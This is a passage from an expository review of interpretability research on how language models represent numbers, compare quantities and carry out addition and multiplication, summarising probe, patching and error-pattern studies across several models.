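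| MLPs | Neurons in four layers each cover a range of start years | Neurons in layer 14 each cover a region of pairs, and neurons in layer 15 combine them |
| Result | Higher scores for all later years | The position of the larger number |

In both GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5, attention brings a number to where the model needs it, and MLP neurons that each handle part of the range together make the full comparison. The results differ because Qwen2.5 can point to one of the numbers in its prompt, while GPT-2 small's year task is to continue "from 1732 to 17", which has no second number to point to. The method found in Qwen2.5 would therefore not solve the year task, and Qwen2.5 may not solve that task the way GPT-2 small does.

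The contrast in representations is less firm than the table suggests, because the two groups ran different tests. Hanna and colleagues removed the ordered directions and found that GPT-2 small mostly did not need them. Hindupur and colleagues swapped directions between prompts and found that this changed the answer. If a model has a spare copy of the information, swapping directions could change its answer even though removing them does little harm. The two models might have looked more alike if both groups had run both tests.

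### Why a straight line can be enough

A curve can still have a direction along which it always rises. Someone who climbs a spiral staircase moves round in circles, but their height alone shows which of two steps is higher. The number vectors in Qwen2.5 lie on a curve after layer 13, and u plays the part of height. The comparison needs nothing else, because

y₁ > y₂ exactly when f(y₁) > f(y₂)

for any function f that always increases. The spacing along the line can be uneven, as on a logarithmic scale, without changing the order.

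Comparing two numbers, unlike adding them, doesn't require their exact positions on the number line. When a model compares 33 with 70, it can be off by several units and still pick the larger number.

The patching experiments left out the difficult case of close numbers, since every pair tested was more than 10 apart and had different first digits. On a logarithmic line, 54 and 55 are about 40 times closer together than 33 and 70. Qwen2.5 gets such close pairs right, so it either reads the line very precisely or also uses the digits. Using the digits would fit Levy and Geva's finding that Llama 3 8B's comparison mistakes depend little on how far apart the numbers are.

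### Where Claude compares on a curve

Some comparisons need more than a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the earlier lines were, and whether the next word still fits. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line, whereas "tin" would fit.

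For each character count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors after the second layer. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variation. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so the researchers could easily have concluded that the model keeps the count on a line.

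To test the curve, researchers replaced the part of the vector that represents a count of 42 characters with the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six directions made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

Attention heads make the first comparison, between the current count and the line width. A head decides where to attend by transforming the vector at the current position and the vector at an earlier position and taking the dot product of the two. If both quantities lay on a line, that product would behave like ordinary multiplication:

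score = count × width

For a width of 50, a count of 42 would score 2,100 and a count of 48 would score 2,400. The score keeps growing with the count, so it doesn't show when the line is nearly full. If the counts and widths lie on a curve instead, a head can rotate one set of points so that a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. The dot product is then greatest when about five characters remain, and the same rotation works for other widths.

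Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in what they call boundary heads. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's transformation, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly smaller than the width. One head's output might not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the combined output of several heads with different offsets separates all the distances that matter.

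A curve in six dimensions can also keep the points for different counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. On a line with 150 evenly spaced positions, either the vectors for large counts would be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart.

In the last step, the model decides whether "aluminum" fits by comparing the remaining characters with the length of the next word. It represents these quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature, and a flat boundary, much like the plane in Qwen2.5, separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary separated places with a line break from places without one with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a simpler layout is enough for this step because the quantities cover a much smaller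 range, from about 1 to 15.

The two models therefore differ partly because different steps are being compared. Haiku uses a curve when attention has to detect that two large counts nearly match, and something close to Qwen2.5's method when it only has to determine which of two small quantities is greater.

The counting mechanism can also fail. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted a line break correctly. They tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. Pairs that distracted the counting heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more.

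### The same size in two notations

Models can fail at comparisons even when their vectors contain the information they need. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested models on questions such as whether 5.7×10² or 580 is larger. The models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. When the notations differed, seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters did badly, and GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time.

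The researchers also trained linear classifiers to read the right answer from the vector at the end of the question. The table shows four of the seven models, with their accuracy before and after training on this task:

| Model | Own answers | Linear classifier | Own answers after training | After training with the classifier's error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
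| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

When the two numbers were within about 15% of each other, estimates of each number's size were too noisy to rank them. In four of the seven models, a classifier trained directly on the comparison did much better on close numbers, so it was doing more than comparing rough sizes. The researchers conclude that these models probably compare the numbers internally, although their answers don't reflect it.

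Part of the gap between the classifiers and the models comes from how it was measured. The classifiers learned from many labelled comparisons, while the models got one solved example. That example caused problems for Llama 2 and Mistral, which nearly always chose the second number whatever the values were. The classifiers read vectors from a prompt without the example. Most of the gap closed once the models also had some training, which suggests that they mainly lacked a reliable way to turn the comparison into an answer.

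Models may make some mistakes because accurate information about size appears too late. For scientific notation, this information was most accurate near the top of the network, where few layers remain to use it. Models with better information in their first three layers also gave better answers. The last column of the table shows results after the researchers trained the models both to answer correctly and to make the comparison easy for a classifier to read. This training raised average accuracy across the seven models from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. The researchers did not change the internal comparison while a model was answering, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the same information as the classifier.

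### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Units cause a similar difficulty, because the larger number can belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on lengths and masses. They describe each question by its margin:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

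Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units in a common base unit, and the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder still.

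A model that converted both quantities to the same unit would also make more mistakes on close pairs if its conversion were imprecise. To distinguish that from a cruder method, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer over the other. They fitted a linear formula to different sets of clues and measured the share of the variation it explained. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on metric lengths, where "close pairs" differ by a factor of about 1.6 at most:

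| Clues in the formula | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| The exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The crudest clues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, best predict the model's preference. They conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, since 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger than a centimetre. When both clues favour the same quantity, the answer is easy. Sasaki and colleagues compare this to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues proposed for arithmetic, although here the preference depends mostly on two clues. The neurons in layer 15 of Qwen2.5 also supply a yes-or-no clue about the numbers, but Sasaki and colleagues did not look for the neurons behind the clue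 in their study.

They tested whether the two clues affect the answer. Using distributed alignment search, they learned one set of directions for the difference between the numbers and another for the difference between the units, then replaced the model's activations along each set with those from a different question. The answers changed as the new differences predicted more often than when they did the same for the two lengths in a common unit. The effect was strongest at the end of the second unit, where the model has first read both quantities. But the learned directions numbered 1,024 in total, compared with two for the plane in Qwen2.5-7B, so they describe what the model stores much less precisely.

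Swapping the lengths in a common unit also worked better than chance. The model therefore seems to have some information about the converted lengths, but its answer depends more on the separate clues. In the mixed-notation experiment, a classifier could read the right answer almost every time. Sasaki and colleagues did not train one, so we can't tell from their experiments how often the correct comparison is present when the answer is wrong. They also studied only immediate answers. A model that reasons in writing first could convert 1.2 m to 120 cm before comparing the lengths.

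## What changes with longer numbers, carries and multiplication?

Llama 3 can add 36 and 59 in one step because 95 is a single token. When a longer answer takes up several tokens, the model has to write the leftmost digits first, even though a carry from the right may change them. People who add on paper avoid this problem by starting on the right.

### A carry that runs through every digit

In 4,567+5,433, only the ones column adds up to 10. The tens, hundreds and thousands each add up to 9, which produces no carry by itself but passes on any carry that arrives:

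| Column | Digits | Sum of the column | Carry received | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7+3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 6+3 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 5+4 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 4+5 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of 4,567 and 5,433 is 10,000. If the second number were 5,432, no column would produce a carry and the answer would be 9,999, so the last digit of the question determines the first digit of the answer. A model with one token per digit has to choose between "1" and "9" first. Llama 3 groups digits in threes from the left, so it reads the operands as "456", "7" and "543", "3", and has to start its answer with either "100" or "999". When the answer is 10,000, its groups don't line up with those in the operands, because "456" stands for 456 tens and "100" for 100 hundreds.

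Such chains are rare in random sums. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so two neighbouring columns both add up to 9 only about 1% of the time. A model that can't handle long chains can still get most random sums right.

### A one-layer transformer that looks two columns ahead

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers. It read and wrote one digit per token, from left to right. The loss for each answer digit fell along its own curve during training, which suggested that the model computes the digits in separate streams.

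Quirke and Barez describe addition with three operations on a pair of digits: adding them and keeping only the last digit, checking whether they produce a carry, and checking whether they sum to 9. To find where the model does this, they replaced the residual stream at each position with its average. Doing so at positions before "=" made no difference, so the model does the whole calculation while it writes the answer.

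For a middle digit, such as the thousands digit, each of the three attention heads reads one pair of digits. One supplies the sum of the thousands digits, another supplies whether the hundreds digits produce a carry or add up to 9, and the third supplies whether the tens digits produce a carry. The MLP combines the three results. Quirke and Barez think it has memorized a table with 60 entries (ten possible sums, three states for the hundreds and two for the tens), but they did not test this. Ablating the head for the digit's own sum raised the loss on additions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

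This procedure misses any carry that starts more than two columns to the right. For the thousands digit of 4,567+5,433, the model would account for the hundreds and tens, which each add up to 9, but not for the carry from the ones. If it followed the same rule in every column, it would answer 9,000. Quirke and Barez predicted this kind of failure from their analysis and then confirmed it. The model did well on 45+55=100 and badly on 445+555=1000. Because such cases are rare, the successful prediction is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism. They did not work out the slightly different procedure that the model uses for the first digits of the answer.

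Quirke, Neo and Barez describe a procedure without this weakness in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024). The procedure classifies each pair of digits as a definite carry, definitely no carry, or undecided, which means the digits add up to 9. An undecided column takes on the state of the column to its right, and the procedure repeats this step until it has settled the carry. In 4,567+5,433, the definite carry from the ones settles the tens, then the hundreds, then the thousands. They report that their later models implement this procedure.

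### How far ahead do language models look?

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that pretrained language models look only one column ahead when they add. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B write one digit per token, so they start the answer to 147+255 with its hundreds digit. According to the paper, they choose that digit using only the hundreds and tens columns. This is enough unless the tens digits add up to 9, as they do here. The hundreds digit then depends on whether the ones digits produce a carry, which the models have to guess.

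Two kinds of evidence support this. When the models were about to write the hundreds digit, linear probes could read that digit accurately, the tens digit less well, and the ones digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The models also made many more mistakes on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, such as 246+155=401 and 256+142=398, than on sums whose tens digits produce a carry on their own, such as 252+163=415.

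The paper calculates that the models should get 97.4% of the first digits right if they guess at random whenever the tens add up to 9. Gemma got 97.1% and Mistral got 94.6%. With a solved example in the prompt, they got 98.0% and 97.5%. The match is less exact than it looks, because the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. When the digits are random, 9 is the most common sum and comes up 10% of the time, so guessing would give about 95%. Gemma does better than that, so it probably uses some information about the ones as well.

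Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, so the model can be unsure whenever the tens add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. Gemma's and Mistral's accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted when the paper went from adding two numbers to adding eleven.

Llama 3 8B seems to have the same limit even though its tokens hold up to three digits. For 111,382+111,634=223,016, it has to write "223" first, and the 3 depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. Llama often got that digit wrong in sums of this kind but rarely when the carry started in the hundreds, so it looks ahead about one digit rather than a whole token.

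### Does Llama separate the digits inside one token?

Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for ones, tens and hundreds, which suggests that the model processes these digits separately. Llama 3 8B reads and writes three-digit numbers as single tokens, so this separation can't come from the tokenizer. They also tested OLMo 2 7B, which has multi-digit tokens too. Swapping one group's activations between two additions produced exactly the intended answer in 44% of cases for the ones, 54% for the tens and 51.5% for the hundreds.

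The neuron groups for different digits aren't perfectly separate. Swapping the ones group in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the answer with only a new ones digit by 31 percentage points, but it also raised the probability of the answer with new ones and tens digits by 11 points. The groups also depend on the operation. Among the 100 highest-ranked neurons per layer for each digit, addition and subtraction shared only 9% to 20%.

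All of these sums avoided carries, so Baeumel and colleagues separately tested whether the groups handle them. They took the ones group's activations from 347+415=762, where 7+5 produces a carry, and put them into 347+231=578. The probability rose most for 572, which has the new ones digit and the old tens digit. If the ones group also controlled the carry, the answer should have become 582. They got the same result when they swapped in a tens group that should have carried into the hundreds.

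This suggests that a different part of the model handles carries, but it doesn't show which part. Neurons outside the ones group still had their activations from the sum without a carry, and these could have kept the tens digit unchanged. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a clearer division in small two-layer networks. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second, attention determines which columns need a carried one, and the MLP adds it. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence of this division in three seven-billion-parameter language models.

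### Why most addition errors are off by one

Errors are evidence about the mechanism in long sums, as they are in the shorter sums that Levy and Geva studied. When Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, 93% of its errors at the fifth digit of the answer were off by one. If the model had stored the total as a point on a line, noise would mostly have changed the last few digits.

These errors fit the noisy-quantisation model of Wen and colleagues, in which Qwen gets each carry by rounding down a noisy estimate of the continuous carry potential Φ. For the thousands digit of 4,567+5,433, the carry potential is

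Φ = 9/10 + 9/100 + 10/1,000 = 1.000

With 5,432 as the second number, it is 0.999. The fitted noise of 0.05 is 50 times the gap between the two values, so the model would get the carry wrong about half the time in both sums, the same as if it looked one column ahead and guessed.

The two accounts predict different error rates for 451+340=791. The tens add up to 9, so a model that looks only one column ahead would have to guess the carry and be wrong half the time. Under the noisy estimate, the carry potential is 0.91, far enough below 1 that noise of 0.05 would cause an error only about 4% of the time. Gemma's better-than-expected accuracy on two-number sums fits the noisy estimate, but Wen and colleagues studied newer models and sums of three or more numbers, so comparing the two papers can't settle the question.

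Errors also clustered near whole-number values of Φ in Qwen3-8B with twelve-digit numbers and in Gemma 3 4B. In Qwen3-4B, the fitted noise rose from 0.05 when adding three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. This would explain why long lists of numbers are hard to add even when each column is easy.

Wen and colleagues also used their probes for the column sum and the carry potential to correct the model's answers, replacing a digit only when it was inconsistent with both predictions. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. The improvement is small, but it shows that the model sometimes has the information for the right digit when it writes the wrong one.

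### Do cleaner waves lead to fewer errors?

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* links accuracy to how closely a model's vectors follow regular waves. Its probe, which can only fit sine waves with adjustable periods, heights and starting points, reads values from 0 to 999. On the last token of a long number in a small Llama model, the probe also read the preceding three-digit piece with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth piece back. The last token therefore holds several earlier pieces, up to a limit.

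The probe also read the correct answer much more often when Llama 3.2 3B went on to answer correctly. To test whether what the probe reads affects the model's answer, the researchers created a vector for each possible answer that the probe would read as that number with high confidence. They then mixed the vector for the right answer into the activations of runs that had gone wrong. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of the wrong multiplications and 42% of the wrong divisions.

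This is good evidence that later layers can use an answer in the form of waves. It is weaker evidence that messy waves cause the errors, because the researchers had to know the right answer and supply it. In another test, which didn't require knowing the answer, they skipped layers that moved the vectors away from the wave pattern, and accuracy on multiplication and division improved in four of six cases.

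Kadlčík and colleagues found that the number vectors of OLMo 2 32B do not follow this pattern. The paper on universal representations left out models with more than 30 billion parameters.

### Multiplication: about the right size, with a wrong digit

Long multiplication produces larger carries than addition. If a and b are the two numbers and the ones column is column 0, then

s(k) = Σ a(i) × b(j), over all pairs of digits with i + j = k

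digit(k) = (s(k) + carry(k)) mod 10

carry(k+1) = (s(k) + carry(k)) / 10, rounded down

Multiplication can produce larger carries than adding two numbers, where the carry is never more than 1. In 99×99, the tens column adds up to 81+81=162. The 8 carried from the ones makes this 170, so the column passes on a carry of 17.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. The best two, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, got 60.8% and 56.4% right. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so they look like good estimates with a wrong digit. For 78×64=4,992, a 1.1% error is about 55, and a wrong tens digit alone can cause a larger error than that. This fits the separate pathways for size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it isn't direct evidence for them,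 since any method that gets the first digits right makes errors of this size.

Noisy quantisation does not explain these errors. Bolton and colleagues calculated the carry potential for two-digit multiplications and fitted the error curve of Wen and colleagues. The curve predicted the error rate worse than a constant would have (R² = −1.74). Errors did not cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number, although accuracy fell with more carries. They suggest that the steps of multiplying digits and adding the products are too entangled for a single rounding error to stand out.

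Qwen3.5-2B's errors in the tens digit follow a different pattern. Of 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% for random errors. For example, when the model gets the tens digit of 4,992 wrong, it is more likely to write 4,972 than 4,982. It seems to preserve a digit's parity better than the digit itself. For the whole product, this is a pattern with period 20, since 4,992 and 4,972 both leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 20. But Qwen writes the tens digit as its own token, so it may only be tracking that digit with a period of 2.

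The effect was weaker in the other two Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Llama and Gemma got less than 30% of the multiplications right, which may hide a similar pattern. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns of Qwen3.5-2B, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, which is what a wrong carry would cause. The paper studies only the models' answers, so it doesn't show which internal steps went wrong.

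### Small networks that learn to multiply

Small transformers struggle most with the middle digits of a product, because these depend on the most pairs of digits and on carries from every column to their right. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer from the ones digit upwards. With ordinary training, a two-layer network and a twelve-layer one each got less than 1% right. The two-layer network learned the first two digits, then the last, then the third, but never the four in between.

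The same small network reached 100% when Bai and colleagues first trained it with written intermediate steps and then removed these a few at a time. In its first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number, and information about their product is stored at that position. In the second layer, heads collect the products needed for the next digit. For the hundreds digit of 4,567×5,433, these include 5×3, 6×3 and 7×4. Ordinary training also succeeded when an added training signal made the network predict the running sum of products. The architecture can therefore do the task, but the network does not learn the method from ordinary training alone.

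The successful network represents digits with waves of period 2, 5 and 10, the same short periods found in GPT-J's helix. In its final layer, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to the first. The network trained in the ordinary way has no such structure.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer to write the answer from left to right without intermediate steps, and changed only whether there were spaces between the digits. The model got 1% of answers right without spaces, in a single training run, and 89%, 80% and 78% with spaces, in three runs from different random starting points. They suggest that each space gives the model a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one, but they did not test other explanations, such as the extra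 computing steps that the spaces provide.

In the successful model, the vector at each space lies on a ring, and its angle corresponds to the carry into the next column. To test whether the model uses the angle, Satariyan and colleagues paired problems that nearly always had the same column sum but had a carry of 5 in one and 10 in the other. They then copied the vector before the thousands digit from one problem into the other. The digit changed to match the new carry in 46% of cases when they copied the vector after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Because the column sums matched, the ring might represent the column sum plus the carry instead of the carry alone. The remaining errors were mostly in the middle digits and almost always off by one, unlike the tens-digit errors of Qwen3.5-2B.

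In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), Qiu, Li and colleagues found another way to make the task learnable. Their transformers did well when only one digit of the second number could vary, but accuracy dropped where the products of several digits overlapped. Reversing the order of the answer digits left accuracy at 0%. Reversing the digits and adding more layers raised it to 8.7%, and including more simple examples in training as well raised it to 99.9%.

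Waves help less with multiplication than with addition. Adding two numbers adds their angles, but no equally simple operation on the angles gives the angle of a product. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) argues that to compute a complete product, a model with wave representations must convert the waves into digits, multiply and add these in columns, carry, and convert the result back into waves. Finding only the last digit is much easier, since a table of the 100 possible pairs of last digits is enough.

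### What still holds, and what remains untested

The short-sum results carry over unevenly:

| Finding from short sums | Longer sums | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Waves represent numbers or digits | A probe reads several tokens of a long number from its last token | Small networks that succeed have waves for digits |
| Heads fetch operands and MLPs combine them | Holds in the one-layer network of Quirke and Barez | Heads also gather pairs of digits in the network of Bai and colleagues |
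| Separate neurons handle separate digits | Holds for three-digit sums in one token, without carries | Not tested |
| Size and last digit follow separate pathways | Fits the off-by-one errors, but no study here traced the pathways | Fits the small relative errors, also untraced |
| The model adds by rotating circles | Not tested across several tokens | No simple equivalent for products |

GPT-J's helix covers only numbers below 100, so a model that adds longer numbers by rotation would need more circles or a separate way to carry.

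A model may represent the operands well and still fail to add longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined Llama 3.2 1B after further training on arithmetic. At the answer position, a linear probe could read the last digit of each operand but hardly ever the last digit of their sum. The paper concludes that training on a limited range of numbers can produce orderly representations without producing a rule for adding numbers outside that range. The sum might still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and the result comes from one small model.
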